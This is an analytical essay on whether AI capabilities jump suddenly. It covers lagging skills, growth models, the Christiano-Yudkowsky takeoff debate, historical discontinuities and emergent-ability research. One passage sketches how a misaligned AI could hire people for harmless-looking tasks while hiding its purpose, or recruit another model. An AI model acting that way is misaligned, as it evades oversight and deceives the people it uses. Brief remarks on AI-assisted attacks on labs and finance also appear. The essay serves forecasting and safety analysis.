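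It also matters where the lagging skill falls in the sequence of tasks. Demirer and colleagues compare preparing a lecture with tutoring. Research, slides and examples for a lecture come one after another, so AI can do them as one block. In tutoring, such work alternates with questions from a student, and each exchange interrupts the chain. The researchers expect AI to enter tutoring mainly as a complete automated tutor, once it can do every part. Tutoring is thus closer to the all-or-nothing case, even though AI can already do many of its parts.

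Demirer and colleagues tested their theory by combining a database of the tasks in each occupation with records of what people use Anthropic's AI for. As predicted, the steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other. People also do more of the steps suited to AI in occupations where those steps are scattered, and AI is more likely to perform a given step in occupations where it also performs the neighbouring ones. These results support the idea of chains, but they don't show that firms reorganise suddenly, because the study compared occupations with each other and didn't follow them over time. The researchers also used a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order, and errors in that order could affect all three results.

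### Removing the last person

In a 2018 essay on takeoff, Christiano expected that output would not jump when AI went from doing nearly all of a process to doing all of it. He wrote, as quoted by Yudkowsky and Christiano, that people who leave a process "will have been modestly improving output" and not acting as a sharp bottleneck. In the three-task example, the person leaves the last task when the AI's quality reaches 1, which is exactly when the person stops adding anything.

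A person doing the one remaining task can slow down the whole job, however good their work is. Suppose a job has ten steps that take a person an hour each, and AI can do nine of them in a minute each. With a person on the remaining step, the job takes 69 minutes, almost nine times faster than before. If AI then does the last step in a minute too, the job takes 10 minutes, about seven times faster again.

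Whether that last gain comes suddenly depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failed attempt at the last step is harmless and easy to notice, as in proving theorems, where a computer can check each attempt, the AI can try again. When it succeeds once in 50 attempts, it needs 50 minutes on average, which is already quicker than the person. At one in ten it needs 10 minutes, and at one in two it needs 2. The firm can remove the person early, and the total time falls gradually from 69 minutes to 10 as the AI improves. But if a single failure is a disaster, as in driving, the person has to stay until the AI is almost perfectly reliable, and then most of the gain comes at once.

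Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's description fits poorly with how machines replaced horses in transport and people in Go. Neither the horses nor the people stayed on to make small improvements. An engine doesn't share the pulling with a horse, so buyers chose between a carriage and a car. These cases show that machines and the workers they replace don't always split the work, but not that performance jumped. A machine that takes over a whole job can still improve gradually before and after the takeover, as in the table's third column.

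The two also disagreed about tasks that people refuse to give up. Christiano expects that at some point AI will make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. Yudkowsky asked whether this would have to include the editors who approve research papers for publication. Christiano replied that he meant overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. He accepted that if a human gatekeeper came to dominate the process, the doubling would never happen and he would have been wrong. In the ten-step job, such a gatekeeper would keep the total time at just over an hour even if every other step became instant.

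### Growth models with people as the bottleneck

An economy contains far more tasks than any one job, and AI will not automate them all at the same time. Davidson's 2023 forecast of a three-year takeoff was an early attempt to model this in detail. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published it, defines AI progress in terms of "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train the largest model, adjusted upward when better algorithms get more out of each unit.

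Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every intellectual task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple version of his model, rising human investment alone closed this gap in about eight years, or twelve with more realistic limits. When the model included AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms, the time fell to five years. When he varied the uncertain inputs together, the median was three years, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than ten months and another tenth more than twelve years.

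Davidson's model can't settle whether a lagging skill causes a jump, because he assumed that AI's abilities improve continuously with research effort. He also left out delays in putting AI to use. He noted that the model could forecast quantities such as economic growth, but not when AI would become superhuman at persuasion or deception, which matter for AI takeover.

In a newer model, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the speed of automation from 70 years of American economic history instead of from computing power. They assume that tasks are "weak links", meaning that even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite as long as people still have to do others. Their rule for combining tasks is from the same family as the generalised means above, with p at about −2.3, which puts it between the harmonic mean and the minimum.

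Under this rule, if AI could do unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and everything else stayed the same, total output would grow by a factor of (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)). σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and Jones and Tonetti set it to 0.3.

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | Total output, as a multiple of today's |
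|---|---|
| 2 percent (roughly all software) | 1.01 |
| 33 percent (roughly all intellectual work) | 1.19 |
| 50 percent | 1.35 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 |
| 99 percent | 7.2 |
| 100 percent | no limit |

By this rule, unlimited software would make the country about 1 percent richer, and unlimited intellectual work of all kinds would make it about 19 percent richer. The last 1 percent of tasks matters more than the other 99 percent. This looks much like the lagging-skill argument, with people's remaining tasks as the missing skill and an enormous overhang that depends on them.

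But Jones and Tonetti don't find a jump when they simulate the future, because real machines have limited productivity and automation takes over tasks one after another. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite in about 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones updated the fast case to 13 percent growth by 2040 and concluded that growth could explode, but slowly (Jones, 2026).

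Jones and Tonetti ran the slow case in three versions. In the first, 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, and growth eventually sinks to a low rate. In the second, machines can in time do every task, and growth eventually explodes. The third lies between these two, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year. The three are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so economic statistics might not show a takeoff coming.

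The figures also rest on some weak measurements. To estimate which tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If past automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that the past is a good guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve machines on all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that specifically improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment,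 because slow-growing human labour is the main limit on economic growth in the model.

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects more directly, arguing that Jones's long list of hard-to-automate tasks fits older machines, each built for one purpose, while modern AI transfers what it learns from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, mainly because of general-purpose robots. He expects economic growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and other limits, such as energy, to hold it back after that.

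The two objections have different consequences for a sudden jump. If companies direct research at bottlenecks, people's remaining tasks disappear sooner, but still one by one. If a single general advance removes many of them together, most of what was slowing growth disappears at once, and growth could accelerate very sharply. So the disagreement is largely about whether the remaining tasks are left to people for the same reason. The historical data can't settle this because, according to Bayesian Investor, the model's sources end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the progress in question. Forecasters are divided on the same point. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress.

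### Harm can come before the benefits

Jones (2026) argues that weak links may delay AI's benefits but speed up its dangers. AI has to strengthen almost every link in a chain to make an economy much richer, but someone may only have to break one link to do great damage. His example is a criminal who uses AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. According to the newsletter Future Economist, this means that harm can begin with AI's first limited uses, even if most of the economic gains come later.

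In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so an attacker can do great damage by disrupting just one. Qualities of 4, 4 and 1 give an output of 16, and cutting any one of them to a hundredth of its value cuts output to a hundredth too. But an attack also involves several tasks, since a hacker has to find a flaw, get in, avoid notice and know which system to damage. A lagging skill can hold up an attack just as it holds up a business, so the danger comes early only if the target's weakest task fails more easily than the attacker's.

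Attackers also differ from firms in how easily they can make up for a skill the AI lacks. All of these economic models assume an employer who wants to split the work and can hire people to do what the machine can't. In the earlier example, the AI has qualities of 4, 4 and q. Let h be the quality at which its human partners do the third task. If the work is split, output is 16 times the larger of h and q. For a firm that hires professionals, h is 1 and output is 16 from the start. For a lone attacker who is a beginner at the third task, h might be 1/16, which brings output down to 1. As q rises from 1/16 to 1, the firm gains nothing and the attacker becomes sixteen times more effective. If the third task is a gate that the attacker can't pass either, the attacker gets nothing until q reaches 1, then gets the full output at once.

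Observers who watch firms may therefore miss the important change. When AI acquires its last missing skill, a company that has always had people for that task sees little difference, but someone without such people may suddenly be able to complete the work. A state or large criminal group resembles a firm because it can recruit specialists, so AI should add to its abilities more gradually.

A misaligned AI system, one with aims that its developers would reject, may have the most trouble making up for a missing skill. It can't openly ask people for help with a plan they would stop, and copies of itself would lack the same skill. It might use a different AI model that has the skill, or pay people for tasks that look harmless by themselves, such as running a laboratory test or signing a contract. This help is less reliable than a colleague's, because the system has to describe each task without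 explaining its purpose, and anyone who works out the purpose can refuse or report it.

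## The historical record of technological jumps and the dispute over near-complete precursors

Older technologies were uneven too. Early aeroplanes couldn't fly far even as they got faster, and telegraphs worked on land for years before anyone laid a cable across an ocean. If unevenness often leads to jumps, the history of technology should contain many jumps.

AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in past trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. They chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data, and left out measures that hardly anyone cares about. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in April 2020, covers 38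 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to book prices.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. A gain worth 100 years of progress that took 5 years is therefore a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

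The study found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, spread over 20 of the 38 trends it examined. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14.

| Event | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
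| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
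| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

The sizes of some of these jumps depend heavily on how the researchers extended the old trend. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, as the data suggest.

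In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) estimates an average of about one large, robust discontinuity per trend per thousand years, which was more than she had expected. Such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. They were most common in secondary features of products, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts counted an average of two large discontinuities, robust or not, per trend across 16 such trends, and none in six trends that measured how well a product did its main job.

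Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a discontinuity of more than ten years. One was the playing strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, when the contest had only two years of earlier results.

### How often unevenness causes a jump

AI Impacts had already cited the rarity of large jumps in its 2018 reply to the argument from uneven skills. That argument should apply whenever one process replaces another, not only to AI. Such replacements are common and large jumps are rare, so unevenness can't often cause large jumps.

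The inference is reasonable, but the later update shows that unevenness led to several of the jumps that did happen. The clearest case is transatlantic flight. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, reached about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and the first planes flew a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years, planes gained speed much faster than ships. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

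Range was the lagging skill here, and the extra speed was the overhang. People couldn't split the work between ships and planes, because a ship can't use a plane's speed. Airspeed itself didn't jump in 1919. According to AI Impacts, the airspeed record had only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, and that came in 1956. Planes jumped 351 years ahead on another measure even though their airspeed improved fairly steadily.

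Grace sees the same pattern in the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast to travel far. Crossing the Atlantic takes a speed of about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for planes. A missile slow enough to fit that trend would have fallen into the sea. Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. That is encouraging, but the forecaster would also have needed to know what speed the crossing required. That speed depends on the width of the ocean, which is easier to look up than the requirements of a dangerous feat.

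The two telegraph cables arguably fit as well, since the telegraph was already fast on land and lacked only a cable that worked under the sea. The first cable failed after about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was far faster than a ship for short messages but slower for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

That makes four of the ten events. All four involved crossing the same ocean, and AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so the share may be much lower in technology as a whole. Still, it is possible both that replacements rarely cause jumps and that a good part of the jumps that do occur come from a lagging trait.

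The survey is also poorly suited to finding the kind of jump the lagging-skill argument describes, because the researchers excluded any record with fewer than two earlier data points. The 1919 flight counts only because ships had been crossing the Atlantic for centuries. If nobody had crossed it before, the flight would have been the first entry on a new measure, and the researchers would have left it out. AI Impacts accepts that it may have systematically missed jumps of this type, because they look like a step from zero to one or affect things that are hard to measure.

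### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what exists just before a breakthrough. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one with nearly the same effect on economic growth and military strength.

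He also argued that if it is worth raising a large sum to train a system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform the world. He therefore predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His prediction means that annual growth, now roughly 3 percent, would reach about 19 percent before it reached 100 percent.

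Yudkowsky replied in a published 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but not that they have nearly the same effects as the breakthrough. He argues that a precursor with 19 of 20 critical insights doesn't necessarily have 95 percent of the later system's intelligence, and that even if it did, its effect on the world could be less than a tenth as large.

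How much ability 19 of the twenty insights provide depends on how the insights combine. If each one adds the same amount of ability, 19 provide 95 percent of the total. If each one doubles ability, 19 provide half. If nothing works without all twenty, 19 provide none.

Christiano replied that he has no strong view about how much of the technology a precursor contains. He claims that earlier systems will be able to do practically the same thing as the decisive one. A long list of shared components doesn't refute that claim. Yudkowsky would need cases in which no earlier system did the same job even moderately well.

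### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main example comes from biology. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, yet their effect on the world is nowhere near 10 percent of ours, and they have not achieved even a partial version of something like spaceflight.

He suggests, as an illustration, that chimpanzees have perception, imagination, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that humans have all of these plus reflection. This is very close to the lagging-skill argument. A passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* likewise compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

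Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. The second increase took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many animal groups first appeared. The equivalent step in AI, a field that dates from the mid-1950s, would take about a year if the proportions were the same. The post calls this comparison of timescales very forced.

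But *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, was closer to modern humans than chimpanzees are. It probably had language but not mathematics, and it spread across most of Africa, Europe and Asia. So a partial version of human abilities had a partial effect on the world.

Christiano's main reply is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and a chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science. Traits that aren't being selected for can change abruptly once selection reaches them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have done this much earlier, and AI companies do care about making their systems useful.

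AI Impacts adds that it is unclear whether humans surpassed earlier hominids in evolutionary fitness by an unusual margin. It also suggests that humans owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, rather than to much better individual brains.

Yudkowsky answers that the human case is still evidence about what is possible. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change must have turned a brain good at a few things into one good at a great many. The abilities that helped people chip hand-axes and outwit each other were later enough to build nuclear plants, without any further change to the brain. AI researchers might come across a similar change. He concedes that progress towards general ability should look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for it.

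Christiano's reply explains how a large overhang could build up in animals, and it gives good reason to expect a smaller one where developers know what is missing and can profit from adding it, as with long-term memory. The reply is weaker for a missing ability that nobody has identified, because developers can't deliberately work toward it, just as evolution couldn't. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the human case shouldn't count for much. That seems right for forecasting when or how AI will improve, but the human case is still the best evidence that a small change can sometimes have an enormous effect.

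### AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and Bitcoin

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky says it contained very little new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Earlier programs could already play Go, just less well, so the case fits Christiano's claim about precursors. They mostly lacked investment. One programmer had written most of Zen, an earlier Go program, while a team of about 15 built AlphaGo with a large company's computers. Christiano accepts that there was a jump but thinks it was worth only a few years of progress.

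Nobody in this dispute measured progress in Go carefully. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts as calling Go a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware, but the 38 trends don't include it.

How fast Go programs improved also depends on whether we measure the whole field or a single training run. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discusses this in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay by fellow researcher Steven Byrnes. Go programs took many years to rise from the level of ordinary human players to that of the best. But AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to better than any human between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Someone following only that run would have had about a day of warning instead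 of years.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also had a less accurate precursor, the first AlphaFold. According to Yudkowsky, only the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, and it succeeded because DeepMind was skilled at combining many ideas that already existed separately. So accuracy crossed a threshold of usefulness, but the first version had already surprised specialists, and they had reason to expect a better one. Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth little compared with the money spent on such research, and so was not a counterexample to his view. This defence is weak because he also said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for.

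Bitcoin comes closer to having no working precursor. Yudkowsky says that nobody launched a digital currency a year earlier with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An earlier digital currency called e-gold did exist, but he notes that it was already illegal, so a version 10 percent better would have achieved nothing. E-gold lacked a way to keep running in spite of regulators.

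This looks like a real gate, but Bitcoin was tiny when it passed through in 2009 and took about twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars. Powered flight began in a similar way. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes weren't planes that flew 80 percent slower. But their first successful plane was so limited that it took another sixteen years before a plane crossed the Atlantic nonstop.

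A new technology without a working precursor therefore won't necessarily have a large effect at the start. It also needs an overhang, which planes had by 1919 but Bitcoin didn't have in 2009.

### Inventions that came late

Christiano's view depends on people finding a valuable idea soon after it comes within reach. Byrnes lists exceptions that he thinks could have come many years earlier: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo bat" (a reshaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025), Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The last is debatable because nobody could have designed a chain reaction before physicists understood the nucleus. Byrnes replies that a similar gap in understanding may be holding back a much more powerful kind of AI today.

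Byrnes concedes that such cases are "rather rare" among technologies with extreme profit potential. Most of his examples are also minor, such as the suitcase with wheels, which is convenient but didn't transform travel. Nuclear chain reactions are the only item on his list that led to one of the ten large jumps in the survey, and they depended on new physics. The list does show that a simple idea can stay unused for decades even when people would pay for it. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

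Yudkowsky adds that breakthroughs often come from poorly funded parts of a field. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny share of spending on transport, and he thinks the first nuclear reactor accounted for a tiny share of spending on military research. Investors might therefore put billions of dollars into AI without funding the approach that matters. Christiano doubts this because he thinks very powerful AI will come from the same techniques that companies already use for everything else.

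Greenblatt applies the precursor argument to Byrnes's scenario. He argues that even a completely new kind of AI would probably appear first in a weaker form, which developers could combine with existing language models. Early versions would also need much more computing power than later ones. He expects someone with a large cluster of computers to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip.

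Another commenter on the essay argues that the brain can't be a device that does nothing until all of, say, twenty innovations are in place, because evolution built it through small changes that each had to be useful when they appeared. Someone else replies that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

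Companies that release a new language model every few months are more like the original engineers, because customers have to find each version useful. The copying problem applies more to researchers who try to reproduce the brain, as Byrnes expects some to do. Their work could look unimpressive for a long time even if it is close to success.

### From past technologies to AI

At the rate Grace reports, a given trend has about a 2 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any twenty-year period. The chance for an average technology is probably lower, because the survey favoured trends that looked likely to jump. But AI progress can be measured in many ways, and a jump in any important measure could matter. If ten measures each had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one jump would be about 18 percent.

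Another problem with measuring jumps in years is that the same increase counts for less in a faster-moving field. Nuclear weapons had more than 2,000 times the explosive power per unit of weight of earlier explosives, which counts as about 7,000 years of progress because explosives had been improving slowly. If a measure already doubles every year, the same increase counts as only about eleven years, and the survey wouldn't classify it as large. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a jump too small for the table above could still be more than anyone is prepared for.

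A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern holds for AI, a first jump would be a reason to expect faster progress rather than a return to the old trend.

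It is also unclear which past cases AI resembles. Yudkowsky compares it with nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, while Christiano compares it with chess programs and the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten calls this exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always find another example that suits it. The historical record supports a low initial probability for any particular jump, but it can't rule one out.

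Christiano isn't certain that progress will be gradual either. According to the same blog, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. That is much higher than the survey's figure for a jump in a single trend, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity.

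## Experiments in which the parts improve smoothly and the whole improves sharply

Most hard tasks take many steps, and failing one step can ruin the whole task. If a system gets each of ten steps right with probability p, it completes all ten with probability p¹⁰, assuming the steps are independent and it can't fix mistakes. It succeeds about once in a thousand attempts at p = 0.5, 35 percent of the time at 0.9, and 90 percent of the time at 0.99. Nearly doubling the reliability of each step therefore takes the system from almost always failing the task to usually completing it.

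A lagging skill has this effect only if the feat uses it many times. In the table below, every other step has a reliability of 0.99, and only the lagging skill changes.

| Reliability of the lagging skill | Full success if 1 step uses it | If 3 steps use it | If all 10 steps use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

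If only one of the ten steps uses the skill, the chance of completing all ten is about 0.91 times the skill's reliability, so it rises in a straight line. If every step uses the skill, most of the improvement comes when the skill is already close to fully reliable. A sudden jump is therefore more likely to come from a skill used at every step, such as keeping track of a plan, than from one used once, such as reading a distorted image to log in.

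The other skills determine how much an improvement in the lagging skill raises full success. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) states that, in a chain of steps, improving one step raises the chance of full success by the size of the improvement, times the chance of reaching that step, times the chance of finishing afterwards. In a ten-step task, raising one step's reliability from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.001 to full success if the other nine steps are each at 0.5, but 0.45 if they are each at 0.99. An overhang thus makes each gain in the lagging skill raise full success by more, but the increase is still proportional to the gain. The rule also explains why progress can be hard to see. In the robot experiments, a better way of grasping objects won repeated comparisons, and then five rounds passed without one success at a whole task.

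### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got almost no arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one, but Google's PaLM later beat guessing with much the same design and 540 billion parameters.

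A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 30 percent of the time scores 0.2 percent, one at 60 percent scores 8 percent, and one at 90 percent scores 59 percent. On a test with 100 questions, the first model will probably score zero, as if it couldn't add at all.

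"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. In GPT-3's arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. When the strict score, which requires every digit to be right, was kept but many more questions were used, the small models did better than chance. The paper also examines the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and finds that over 92 percent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. It also describes how new "emergent" abilities were produced in image-recognition models by counting a model as correct only when it got several images in a row right.

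This is strong evidence that smooth progress in the parts can look like a jump in the whole, but it doesn't show that every jump is an illusion. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves said that language models may still have real emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had also considered strict scoring and thought it an incomplete explanation, because jumps occurred on tasks where the model chooses a single answer, so partial credit for getting some digits right doesn't apply.

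### Jumps that remain under a graded score

Later experiments found jumps even in continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy stayed flat until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell below a certain level. The probability the models assigned to the right answer, a continuous score, began to rise at the same point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

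The results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) partly support both sides. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models in a range of sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting point. They then tested the models on adding longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't, with few in between. The groups remained distinct under a graded score. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but someone who trained only one model of each size might see a jump.

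Developers of the largest models are in the first position because each training run is so expensive. Zhao and colleagues' findings don't prevent the surprise for these developers, but they show that its timing is partly luck. They also found that no model below a certain size learns the method, and that this minimum can be well below the size at which most models succeed.

In the same study, the required answer format acted as something close to a gate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A model needs knowledge to do well on it, but must also answer in that format. The researchers took a small language model, replaced its last layers with random ones and retrained it, 80 times for each mixture of training data. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most of the models scored almost zero because they didn't give valid answers. At 10 percent, some still scored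 almost zero, while others scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored about 25 percent or more. There was little overhang, since most of the jump was from invalid answers to guesses, and only some of the models went on to show knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) reach a related conclusion with larger models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Unlike older models, newer ones have often practised the kind of task that a test contains. When the researchers adjusted for this practice, emergence largely disappeared, even in cases that the choice of score can't explain. Accuracy on MMLU also began to rise at a much smaller model size. The smaller models apparently had more usable knowledge than their results suggested, but lacked practice in showing it.

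When a missing skill takes little training to add, safety evaluators can add it early and measure how strong the model's other skills already are. But if that training is all the model lacks, someone who wants to misuse the model can add the skill too.

### Whether a better score makes the jump less real

A graded score shows that the parts improved smoothly, but it doesn't change the outcome when only complete success counts. Someone with nine digits of a ten-digit code still can't open the lock. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a yes-or-no score but gradually under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what it means to master the task, not only on the mathematical form of the score.

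An attack that works only if every step succeeds may have a sudden effect, however researchers score it. A graded score is still useful because it can provide advance warning of the attack, provided that someone knows the steps and measures them.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested nineteen models on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Their scores stayed near zero until training computation reached a certain level, then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a trend to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the five best. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Since division is easy for such models, the most likely reason is that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

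Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast the jump itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they gave small models extra training on a task at which the models could only guess. The jump then appeared in weaker models, and how much weaker depended on the amount of extra training. From that pattern, the researchers could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Fourfold is a small increase in a field where computation grows so quickly, but it may be enough to warn a developer about its next model.

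Researchers can also look inside a model for a component that the new ability requires. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains in small language models to the moment when they learn which earlier words to attend to. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used one such component to predict when 30 small models would learn to continue a repeated sequence. The models gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which they had formed the component, and the component typically gave warning 15 percent of the training run in advance.

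But in an artificial language where that component was useful for its own sake, it appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the full ability, giving ten false alarms. A rule that also checked the rest of the mechanism gave none. A strong precursor is therefore little help in predicting when an ability will appear if the observer doesn't know what else is missing. For abilities such as deception, nobody has a comparable list of parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Its example is that models became much better at adding large numbers, without being made larger, once people told them to work step by step.

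### Drawing a small blue triangle

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how separate skills combine during training. They trained an image generator on pictures of circles and triangles, each red or blue and large or small, using only four of the eight possible combinations. They then asked it for the other four, including a small blue triangle, which differs in at least two traits from every shape in the training pictures.

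The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data. It learned colour more slowly because most of the training pictures were red, and it still strongly favoured red up to the tenth pass. By about the twentieth pass, it could use blue in the easier new combinations. It could not draw small blue triangles until around the fortieth, when that ability appeared suddenly.

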